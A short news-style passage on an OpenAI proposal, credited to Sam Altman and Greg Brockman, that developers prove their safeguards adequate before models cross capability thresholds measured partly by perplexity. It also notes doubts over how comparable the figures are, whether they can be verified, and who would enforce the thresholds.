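By 1 December 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that all developers meet common standards. OpenAI wants companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold, so that careful companies do not fall behind. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and do not reflect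 improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.
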